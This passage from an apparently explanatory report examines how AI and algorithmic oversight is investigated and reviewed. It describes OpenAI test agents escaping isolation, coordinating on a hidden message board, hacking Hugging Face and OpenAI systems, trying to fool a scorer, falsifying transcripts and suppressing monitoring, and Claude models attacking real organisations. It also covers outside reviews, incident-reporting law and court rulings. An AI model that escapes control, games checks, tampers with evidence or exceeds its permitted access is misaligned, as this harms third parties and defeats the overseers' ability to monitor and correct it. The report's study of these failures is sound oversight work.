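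| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Security staff found the break-in, rebuilt the service and let tests resume |
| 8–13 July | Reached the internet again and, from 11 July, broke into Hugging Face | It didn't detect the attack |
| 19–20 July | Broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | After another alert, staff stopped the tests and traced the Hugging Face attack to them |

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on the earlier alerts, which are the most important finding about human oversight. In June, the monitoring tool worked, and the people who responded traced the activity to the test and found the improvised message board. They could have had the test stopped but judged that unnecessary.

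OpenAI gives little explanation for that decision. It says the significance of the messages "[was] not apparent" to the leaders responsible for responding to incidents, and that it is still reviewing its procedures. NTSB-style investigators would also ask what the on-call staff knew, whether they had authority to stop an important test, and whether they expected trouble if they stopped one unnecessarily.

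OpenAI explains the agents' behaviour more fully. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some may be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Agents were more likely to join the board when they had longer to work. OpenAI found that training had rewarded some earlier cheating and probing of computer systems, and that both had become more common as training went on.

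It has since tightened the isolation of its test systems and expanded its monitoring. Staff who receive the most serious alerts must now pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule directly addresses what went wrong in June, when a doubtful case was left running.

OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be right, but OpenAI improved the monitoring after learning what the agents had done, and it hasn't said how many false alarms the system would raise. An alert also wouldn't have been enough by itself, since the June alert didn't stop the test. A better check would be to stage harmless breakouts at unannounced times and measure how long staff take to stop them.

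### The outside review

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. Their 91-page analysis came out the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the outside team's methods and their limits.

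| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators | Its own staff, lawyers and outside security experts | Three researchers |
| Time | About five weeks from the final alert to publication | Six days on site, over three visits |
| Period examined | April to July | 26 June to 13 July, with nearly all the evidence from 7 July onwards |
| Main evidence | Its own logs, and reviews of millions of training and test runs | About 1,300 agent transcripts, over 70,000 messages and files, and talks with nine OpenAI researchers |
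| Why the agents attacked | To find solutions to their tasks | Mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could fool it |

About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. The researchers had planned to spend only two days at OpenAI. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a much fuller set of transcripts.

To check how complete that set of transcripts was, the team took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the transcripts came from agents responsible for well over 95% of the messages. Because some transcripts had gaps, the team estimated that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. It could make this estimate only because the messages and the transcripts were separate records.

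The two reports differ on why the agents attacked. Each agent had to break into a program in a specified way and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The agents worked out how to produce the proof without breaking in, but their written reasoning shows that they expected a scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them. METR found that most of their joint work aimed to deceive this scorer, and that they attacked Hugging Face to look for clues. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the proof they already had.

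The right remedy depends on the agents' motive. If agents only want answers, a company can protect itself by hiding the answers better. Agents that try to deceive a scorer may also tamper with the evidence investigators need. METR found falsified entries, all small and easy to spot, in roughly 7% of the transcripts. OpenAI says none of the tampering it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. Both findings could be true if METR and OpenAI examined different records, but METR couldn't resolve this because it didn't see OpenAI's report before publication.

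The outside team also had far too much material to read, so it used GPT-5.6 Sol agents to search the transcripts, using about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. The agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. One missed a large amount of data for an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. The researchers saw no sign that it lied to them but weren't confident they would have noticed. Their accounts of the episodes they checked by hand are therefore more reliable than their broader impressions.

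OpenAI's restrictions and earlier actions left other questions unanswered. The researchers couldn't run the main model involved because OpenAI had quarantined it after the attack. That was sensible, but it prevented anyone outside OpenAI from testing whether the model would do the same thing again. OpenAI copied the messages on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough control to edit them. METR thinks the agents probably didn't edit them but can't rule it out.

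OpenAI and the researchers also agreed not to examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, how well the safeguards had worked, or whether the planned repairs were adequate. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of the early alerts and the repairs. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected that the team was far too small and asked why nobody was investigating the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own systems.

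METR says it worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some wording and redactions but not its conclusions. An investigator with the NTSB's legal powers would have less reason to worry, because it wouldn't need an invitation. Common Dreams reports that Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI have called for a federal agency to investigate AI companies.

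### METR's proposal for future investigations

On 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR set out what a fuller investigation would need. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a plan in which companies would record every case of an agent seriously violating people's intentions, then investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead, or at least review, those investigations.

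The investigators would first establish what happened, including which safeguards were on, whether the agents deceived anyone and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in the model's training and judge whether the company's planned remedy would address it. For this they would need to:

- run the models and try to reproduce the behaviour
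- read complete transcripts
- interview staff
- search the training data for similar behaviour.

In the most thorough investigations, researchers would also train models without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

At OpenAI, METR got transcripts and interviews but no access to the main model or its training data. Six of the seven questions METR answered were similar to ones it had proposed. OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the test itself had encouraged the behaviour.

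The proposal would fill most of the gaps in the Hugging Face review. But it focuses on models, and the Tempe inquiry suggests that investigators should examine managers just as closely. Even a full account of why the agents cheated would not explain why people who knew about the message board let the test continue.

### Anthropic's incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were online because of a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular.

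Anthropic started the review on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests that day and notified the organisations on 27 July. The earliest break-in happened in April. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the break-ins.

Anthropic said it was following "blameless postmortem" practice and initially described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its own models had broken into a real website after Irregular mistakenly left a test connected to the internet. This supports Anthropic's description, because two companies' models making the same mistake with the same partner suggests that the set-up was at fault.

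The Claude models didn't all respond alike. Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company and carried on. Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. Its malicious software ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic warns that this wasn't a controlled comparison, but the set-up alone can't explain why one model stopped and another didn't.

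Anthropic's diagnosis later changed. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) shows that by 31 August the company was working on the models' behaviour as well as security. SecurityWeek reports that a later assessment identified Mythos 5's recklessness as the main concern. The assessment also disclosed a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic's first search had missed a batch of transcripts, which it found only while gathering material for METR's outside review, before that review had produced any findings.

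METR has better terms at Anthropic than it had at OpenAI. According to Anthropic, METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and staff may share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two organizations can extend it. As of 23 November, METR's online publication list didn't include a report on these incidents, so there is no independent finding yet on which of Anthropic's explanations is right.

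Detection times varied widely. In a separate test, AISI deliberately gave agents internet access. Security monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the test began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. OpenAI took eight days from the first breach of Hugging Face to detect a problem. Anthropic took about three months to find its April incident and seven months to find the one from January.

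### Legal duties to report incidents

Companies chose to publish most of this information. Two laws require some incidents to reach an authority, though neither guarantees an independent investigation.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report a serious incident to the national authority once they establish that their system caused it or probably did. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The deadline is usually 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but it is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread breach of rights or disruption of critical infrastructure.

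The provider must then investigate, and it must tell the authority before changing the system in any way that could affect a later analysis of the causes. However, the main rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty under Article 55 to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The report must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies and briefly describe what happened. The public can't obtain individual reports, but from 2027 the office will publish an anonymized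 annual summary.

The Hugging Face attack may not qualify. Most of the law's categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Agents falsified parts of their transcripts, but OpenAI says there was little evidence that they tried to mislead human reviewers. A company could reasonably argue either side, which is a weakness in a law meant to alert the state to such events.

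Both deadlines also depend on the company finding out. Anthropic's January break-in would have started no clock until August.

### Why one incident doesn't give a failure rate

An incident can disprove a claim that a safeguard always works. To estimate how often it fails, one must also know how many times somebody needed it and what share of its failures came to light:

failure rate ≈ known failures ÷ (share of failures that come to light × times needed)

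Suppose an investigator confirms that a company's staff failed to stop a dangerous test once last year.

| | Every failure comes to light | One failure in ten comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| Staff needed to stop 20 tests | 5% | 50% |
| Staff needed to stop 2,000 tests | 0.05% | 0.5% |

The same incident could happen with a safeguard that fails half the time or with one that fails once in 2,000 times. Even these figures depend on treating the one known failure as typical, when it could have been the result of unusually good or bad luck.

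Anthropic's review is rare in giving the total number of test runs. Six of 141,006, or about one in 23,500, ended in a known break-in. This rate doesn't measure how often a model attacks a real system when it comes across one, because most runs may never have led a model to a real target. If only 60 had, the models would have attacked in 10% of those runs. Four of the six runs also involved the same test and the same organisation, so they are closer to one repeated failure than to four separate ones.

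Investigators can estimate how many failures they have missed by having two teams search separately. If one team finds 20 failures and the other finds 15, 10 of which are also on the first team's list, then the first team found two thirds of the second team's failures. This suggests that it found about two thirds of all failures, which would make the total about 30. The teams found 25 between them, so they missed about five. The true number missed is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the obvious failures and miss those that agents or staff carefully concealed.

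## What do courts and other legal review bodies decide?

Even with an accurate failure rate, a court needs a legal standard to decide whether anyone broke the law. Suppose a caseworker catches 60% of the errors that a benefits agency's AI system makes. If the law only requires a person to take part in each decision, the agency would comply even if she caught 10%. If the law requires "effective" oversight, as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will, a judge needs to know the rate and decide whether 60% is enough.

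Courts and other legal review bodies decide whether an AI system or its use is lawful and whether the human involvement met the legal standard. To decide this, they look at what the person did and how often the mechanism works. The law also determines who must prove these facts. If nobody has measured what the human reviewers catch, the side with the burden of proof may lose on that point even if its reviewers are good.

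### SCHUFA's credit scores

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based "solely" on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents.

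SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that predict whether people will repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in court papers, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its methods in general terms but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it made no decisions, because the lenders did. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, so she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU Court of Justice to interpret Article 22.

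In *OQ v Land Hessen* (7 December 2023), the Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to give someone a contract. The Court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in the law. SCHUFA could explain the score but would say it hadn't made a decision, while the lender could say that an employee had made the decision and couldn't explain the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

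The ruling depended on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice took this as given, since its job was to interpret the law, and sent the case back to Wiesbaden. It set no figure for how much reliance on a score is too much. A bank in another case could still argue that its staff treat the score as one factor among many, and a national court would then need evidence from the bank's files.

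A high refusal rate among applicants with low scores wouldn't be enough to show that a bank relies on the score. A bank that refuses 98% of them might have refused most of them anyway because of their low incomes. Comparing applicants whose files are alike except for the score would be a better test. Neither figure would show whether the score is accurate, but Article 22 would apply either way.

The Court went further in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on her data, and that a mathematical formula alone was not enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs both sides' interests. A judge could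 therefore get evidence about a scoring system that customers can't see.

### The Uber drivers

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide whether human review of Uber's automated decisions was meaningful. Uber had closed the accounts of drivers in Britain and Portugal after its software flagged signs of fraud. Uber said a specialist team had reviewed the cases, so the decisions weren't solely automated. A lower court accepted this argument in 2021.

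On 4 April 2023 the appeal court reversed that finding because Uber hadn't shown that the reviews were much more than symbolic. Uber hadn't explained its reviewers' qualifications or knowledge, and the reviewers hadn't spoken to the drivers before closing their accounts. In a related ruling the same day, the court treated several of Uber's other processes, including fraud scores and the matching of drivers to rides, as automated decisions that Uber had to explain.

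Uber lost because it gave too little evidence of what its reviewers did. Nobody had told the court what share of false fraud alerts the reviewers missed, and it made no finding on this. Uber would have had a much stronger case if it had planted false alerts among real ones and shown that reviewers usually rejected them, though the law didn't require this test. A company could also win such a case by showing that skilled staff spent an hour on every file, even if they still missed most of the errors.

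The court ruled that Uber's review was a formality and ordered the company to explain its decisions. In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber still hadn't adequately explained its decisions about two of the drivers, and by then the company owed €584,000 in penalties. Such a ruling doesn't guarantee that a company will explain itself promptly.

EU law has since become stricter. The Platform Work Directive of 2024, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Platforms must also give the people who oversee their systems the authority to override those systems, and protect them from dismissal for doing so. That protection would have helped the Polish caseworkers who feared trouble with their supervisors. Courts will still have to decide whether a human really made the decision.

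### Weapons reviews under Article 36

Drivers and borrowers can take a company to court after a decision harms them. For weapons, international law requires a legal review beforehand. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to review any new weapon, means or method of warfare that they study, develop, acquire or adopt. They must determine whether using it would be unlawful in some or all circumstances.

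Each state reviews its own weapons, usually through military lawyers advised by engineers and doctors. No international body checks the result, and states don't have to publish it. The United States hasn't joined the treaty but carries out legal reviews under its own policy.

The lawyers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at a military target and limit its effects. The last question depends partly on accuracy for a rifle, but for a weapon that picks its own targets, it depends on how reliably the software tells a military vehicle from a civilian one. Lawyers can't learn that from a description of the design.

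Suppose a drone searches for enemy radar vehicles and attacks them without human approval. In 500 independent trials with civilian vehicles nearby, it never attacks a civilian vehicle. As with a refusal test that finds no failures, the lawyers can be 95% confident that the drone would attack one in fewer than about 0.6% of similar situations. They would need to know whether the trials included buses, smoke, poor light and an enemy trying to fool the sensors. If engineers then retrain the software on new images, the 0.6% figure applies only to the old version.

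### The Pentagon's approval process

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, reissued in January 2023, adds approval by senior officials to the legal review. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It requires a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't ban such weapons or require a person to approve each strike.

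| Stage | Officials who must approve | What they check |
|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The design allows for human judgement, there are plans to test it, and lawyers have done a preliminary review |
| Before use in the field | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman | Realistic tests support the claims made for the system, operators have training and procedures, and lawyers have completed their review |

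The tests must resemble real operations, including an enemy's likely countermeasures. After a change to the system, testers must check that its safety features still work. Officials must approve the weapon again if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings differ substantially from those they approved. This is a sensible way to handle retraining, but somebody in the department has to decide which changes are substantial. A series of small updates could alter a weapon a great deal even if no single update seemed to need a new review.

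Several kinds of system don't need the senior approval, including some that defend bases and ships from sudden attack under an operator's supervision. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets a person has selected, don't need it either, but they still need testing and legal review. The exemption relies on that person's judgement, yet an operator who accepts every target a computer suggests would meet the definition while exercising very little. The deputy secretary can waive the senior approval, but not the legal review, when there is an urgent military need.

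Weapon reviews are hard to verify because of secrecy. The public can rarely see whether reviewers rejected a weapon or what error rate they accepted. A government has good reason to hide test results that would show an enemy how to fool a weapon. But the lawyers, testers and approving officials all work for the organisation that wants the weapon, so the review has much the same weakness as a company's test of its own product. A US defence law for the 2025 financial year requires periodic reports to Congress on approvals and deployments of lethal autonomous weapons, which gives legislators some chance to ask questions.

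### Anthropic and the Defense Department

A supplier can try to set stricter limits than the law does. Anthropic did this for its Claude models through a usage policy, and the dispute over it led to two conflicting court rulings in 2026. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how the limits worked in practice.

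Since March 2025 the department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) had used Claude Gov, a version made for national security work. The policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Lin called this "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic couldn't enforce it technically, see the department's prompts, or shut down a model once the department had it. Claude Gov included a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but it couldn't block anything and Anthropic couldn't read the scores.

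Before using each new Claude model, the department and its cloud suppliers tested its security and compared its answers with those of other models and people. Anthropic didn't run or supervise these tests, and they didn't cover whether officials obeyed the usage policy. Only the department could check whether anyone kept to the two limits Anthropic had set, so Anthropic would have had no direct way to find out if an official had used Claude for banned surveillance.

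In autumn 2025 the Defense Department demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for such warfare and that surveillance law didn't account for what AI makes possible. He offered to help the department move to another supplier. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department.

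On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth directed his department to label Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. In a four-page memo, Under Secretary Emil Michael argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also said the company had wanted officials to call it for permission whenever they needed an exception to its limits.

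The department's practical concern is understandable, since a commander faces uncertainty when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave this uncertainty too little weight. Acting attorney general Todd Blanche had written in April that operational control belongs to the military, "not a tech company".

OpenAI accepted different terms. The published parts of its agreement with the department allow all lawful uses, but bar its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each strike, so this excludes much less than Anthropic's ban. The terms also let the department's own lawyers largely decide what is lawful, unless somebody brings a case.

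### Two rulings on the same company

The government had used two laws to exclude Anthropic, so two courts heard the company's challenges. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld one exclusion by two votes to one, a month after Lin had struck down the other.

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
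|---|---|---|
| Law the government relied on | Section 3252, on supplies for national security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes, because the law is aimed at covert sabotage by an adversary | No |
| Could Anthropic make Claude fail? | It couldn't reach deployed models, and the department could test new ones | It could train Claude to enforce its restrictions, so the department's fear was reasonable |
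| Result | The label was unlawful, punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair process | The exclusion stands |

The courts' accounts of Claude are easier to reconcile than their rulings, because Anthropic can't alter a model that the department already has but could train the next one to refuse more. It would be useful to know how often Claude Gov refuses work that the contract allows. Testers could measure this by applying the methods for testing refusals to realistic military requests that Claude ought to accept.

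The appeals court didn't need such a measurement. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court only asked whether the secretary's decision was reasonable, and resolved ambiguity in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The court relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency. This appears to be the episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that Lin also discusses. The agency there was using the commercial Claude, which has active safeguards that Claude Gov lacks, so the refusals are weak evidence of how Claude Gov would behave in a war.

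Steptoe reports that the second piece of evidence was Anthropic's claim that a possible operation would break its terms. Lin's order describes a disputed episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Amodei later told the department that the company had no objection, and the government identified no attempt to stop Claude's use.

According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges who upheld the exclusion accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but said its motives didn't matter under the 2018 law. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not to punish an American company for openly building safety restrictions.

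The department can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, though this ruling doesn't bar other agencies from using Claude. Lin also accepted that the department could choose its suppliers. But she rejected both the use of a law against sabotage and a ban on unrelated business that the government conceded had no basis in statute.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to the request, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured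 the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

Neither ruling establishes whether Claude is reliable enough for the uses Anthropic banned, or creates a way for an outsider to check how the military uses a model. A future contract with limits like Anthropic's could also give an inspector with a security clearance access to a sample of prompts. The supplier would then not have to rely only on the military's promise to follow the limits, and the military could still keep its operations secret from the supplier.

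### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. He alleges that OpenAI broke the state's law against unfair and deceptive business practices, and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms or endangers a whole community. No court has yet ruled on the allegations, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

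Several of the allegations concern safeguards:

- OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring.
- The attack was foreseeable because the test environment was flawed and lacked proper oversight, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).
- OpenAI's public promises about safety were deceptive, because its models had cheated, hidden misbehaviour and tried to deceive their monitors.
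- Agents working inside OpenAI could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, which OpenAI itself had reported in October.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI company has identified. He pointed to OpenAI's stronger safeguards and the technical and independent reports it has published, and said OpenAI will keep working with the attorney general (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

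To prove deception, the state would have to compare OpenAI's public statements with what it knew at the time. The court could order OpenAI to produce internal messages, including any that explain why staff let the test continue after the June alert. For the nuisance claim, the state argues that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs its social value, so the court may have to consider how likely such escapes were and what preventing them would have cost.

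Bonta says the attack was one of 80 known incidents. IBTimes UK explains that the figure comes from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These incidents could help the state show that OpenAI knew its safeguards could fail. But they weren't 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and a failure rate can't be calculated without the number of tests.

The state wants the court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from unlawful conduct. It also seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe only $200,000, so the orders could matter far more than the penalties. A judge who ordered "adequate monitoring" would, like a regulator, need a way to tell whether the new monitoring works.

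### When to use legal review

Legal review is necessary when people disagree about what the law requires or who has the power to decide. Testing could not have shown whether SCHUFA's score counts as a decision, or whether Congress let the defense secretary exclude a supplier that meant no harm. Legal review is also useful when someone needs a binding remedy, or when an operator will hand over evidence only under a court order.

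A court can act only when someone with the legal right to bring a case does so. OQ first had to learn that a score had counted against her, and Uber's drivers had the help of a union and a campaign group. People whom an algorithm wrongly refuses may never know they have a claim. Official reviewers need a mandate instead, so a general-purpose model that helps officers choose targets could escape a weapons review if nobody classifies it as a weapon or a means of warfare.

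Legal review can also come too late or happen only once. The Hesse authority rejected OQ's complaint in June 2020, and the Court of Justice interpreted the law three and a half years later. Weapons lawyers review a system before it is used in combat, but they may never see how it performs there unless a later change triggers another review.

Judges and military lawyers seldom test a system themselves, so they depend on technical witnesses, who often work for one of the parties. Much of Lin's account of what Anthropic can and can't do to Claude came from the company's head of public sector. The government offered no evidence to contradict him and relied on some of what he said. His evidence may well be right, but the court didn't have to test it as an auditor would. Courts can appoint neutral experts, but they often rely on the parties to supply the evidence.

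Claimants who can't afford an expert have a harder task. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, should help some of them. Bauer notes that the directive includes duties to disclose evidence, and lets courts presume that a product was defective or caused the harm when technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove. The company can try to rebut the presumption, which gives it a reason to test its safeguards before anyone sues.

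## What do independent public reviewers add?

Independent public reviewers can often choose what to examine, whereas courts must wait for a case. Some reviewers have the legal power to demand evidence, while others have to rely on what they can find, request or test.

| Reviewer | Evidence it can reach | Common gaps |
|---|---|---|
| National audit office | Government files, software and staff | Private companies' own systems |
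| Royal commission | Documents and sworn testimony, which it can demand | Matters outside its terms of reference |
| Parliamentary committee | Public answers, and documents it requests or orders | Witnesses who live abroad; technical tests |
| Ombudsman | Complaints, and the files of the agency concerned | Organisations outside its remit |
| Academics, journalists and campaign groups | Published documents, freedom of information requests, leaks, and tests of products that anyone can use | Internal logs and workplaces |
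| Rating projects | Published documents and test results, and companies' answers to questionnaires | Proof that the answers are true |

Reviewers without legal powers can check refusals more easily than they can check human oversight. FAR.AI could attack four companies' models without a court order, but such reviewers need an agency's permission to watch its caseworkers.

Independent reviewers also can't make anyone act on a warning. In 2020, researchers told the Dutch justice ministry that Oxrec, an algorithm used in probation, could lead indirectly to ethnic profiling because it used postcodes. DutchNews.nl (2026) reports that the ministry took this "very seriously" but thought there was enough scientific evidence that neighbourhood and income were relevant. Officials now can't rule out that the system led to some people leaving prison too early or getting longer sentences, though they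 think this very unlikely.

### Nine Dutch government algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit, or Algemene Rekenkamer, examines whether government policy works and whether ministries carry it out efficiently. In 2021 it drew on existing laws and standards to write a framework of more than 50 questions for judging an algorithm. The questions cover governance, the model and its data, privacy, and IT security, and ethical principles are part of all four. The following year it applied the framework to nine algorithms in use.

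For *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), the Algemene Rekenkamer required each agency to show, with documents, how it had reduced each risk. At least two auditors used the documents and interviews to rate each measure as effective, partly effective or ineffective, and the agency could respond before the rating became final. An algorithm failed if a high risk remained on any of the most important points, and three algorithms passed.

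| What the algorithm does | Result | Main reason for failing |
|---|---|---|
| Matches traffic fines to addresses | Pass | |
| Alerts councils to possible errors in welfare payments | Pass | |
| Helps decide who is medically fit to drive | Pass | |
| Helps decide housing benefit claims | Fail | Weak IT controls, including over who could use or change it |
| Helps decide state pension claims | Fail | The same |
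| Scores businesses' applications for coronavirus aid | Fail | The same |
| Checks the quality of passport photographs | Fail | A supplier ran it, and the agency couldn't check how it worked |
| Searches for earlier registrations of migrants | Fail | Poor agreements with the supplier, and no proof that its controls worked |
| Predicts where and when crime is likely | Fail | The police didn't check it for bias |

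The auditors chose algorithms that seemed risky, so the results don't mean that two thirds of all Dutch government algorithms would fail.

Four of the nine could approve an application automatically, but only an official could reject one. The auditors looked closely at the official's role in the coronavirus aid scheme. The algorithm approved low-risk applications and sent the others to an official, with advice on what to look at. The official read the whole application and made the decision. But the agency had never analysed the differences between what businesses asked for and what they got, so nobody knew whether it was approving and rejecting the right applications.

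The auditors didn't test officials on cases with known answers, so a pass is good evidence that an agency had controls in place, but weaker evidence that its decisions were right. The audit was still much more useful than a glance at the paperwork. It revealed, for example, that the passport agency couldn't tell whether its software rejected more photographs of people of some nationalities.

The state secretary for digitisation asked departments to fix the problems and check whether they could responsibly keep using the six algorithms in the meantime. The departments' own technology and privacy officers said they could. The police and the migration directorate disputed some of the findings. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) calls their response "particularly worrying". The police argued that the auditors had applied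 the GDPR even though a separate law governs police data.

The Netherlands Court of Audit examines three algorithms in each yearly audit, according to a letter to parliament, Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). In 2024 it counted 433 AI systems that the government was using or had tested. About half lacked a proper risk assessment, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024), and only 5% appeared in the public register, according to the Court's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024).

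The police eventually stopped using the crime-prediction system. They did so quietly, according to a newspaper article that prompted the questions and answers in *Vragen van het lid El Abassi (DENK)* (El Abassi and Van Weel, 2026). The audit may have contributed, but the timing doesn't prove it. The Algemene Rekenkamer has since told members of parliament that the police took no measures against indirect discrimination in iTrechter, another of their algorithms. It found a similar fault in a different system in 2022.

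### The Robodebt Royal Commission

Robodebt was an Australian scheme, begun in 2015, to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. It took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight.

Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. She correctly reported no income while claiming, but the averaging spread her earnings across the whole year, as if she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight. The scheme could then demand that she repay benefits she was entitled to.

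Officials used to investigate such mismatches themselves and could ask an employer for payslips before claiming a debt. Robodebt removed most of this work and left people to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips that were years old. The officials had been a useful safeguard because they collected evidence the computer didn't have. An official who only approved the averaged figure would have added very little.

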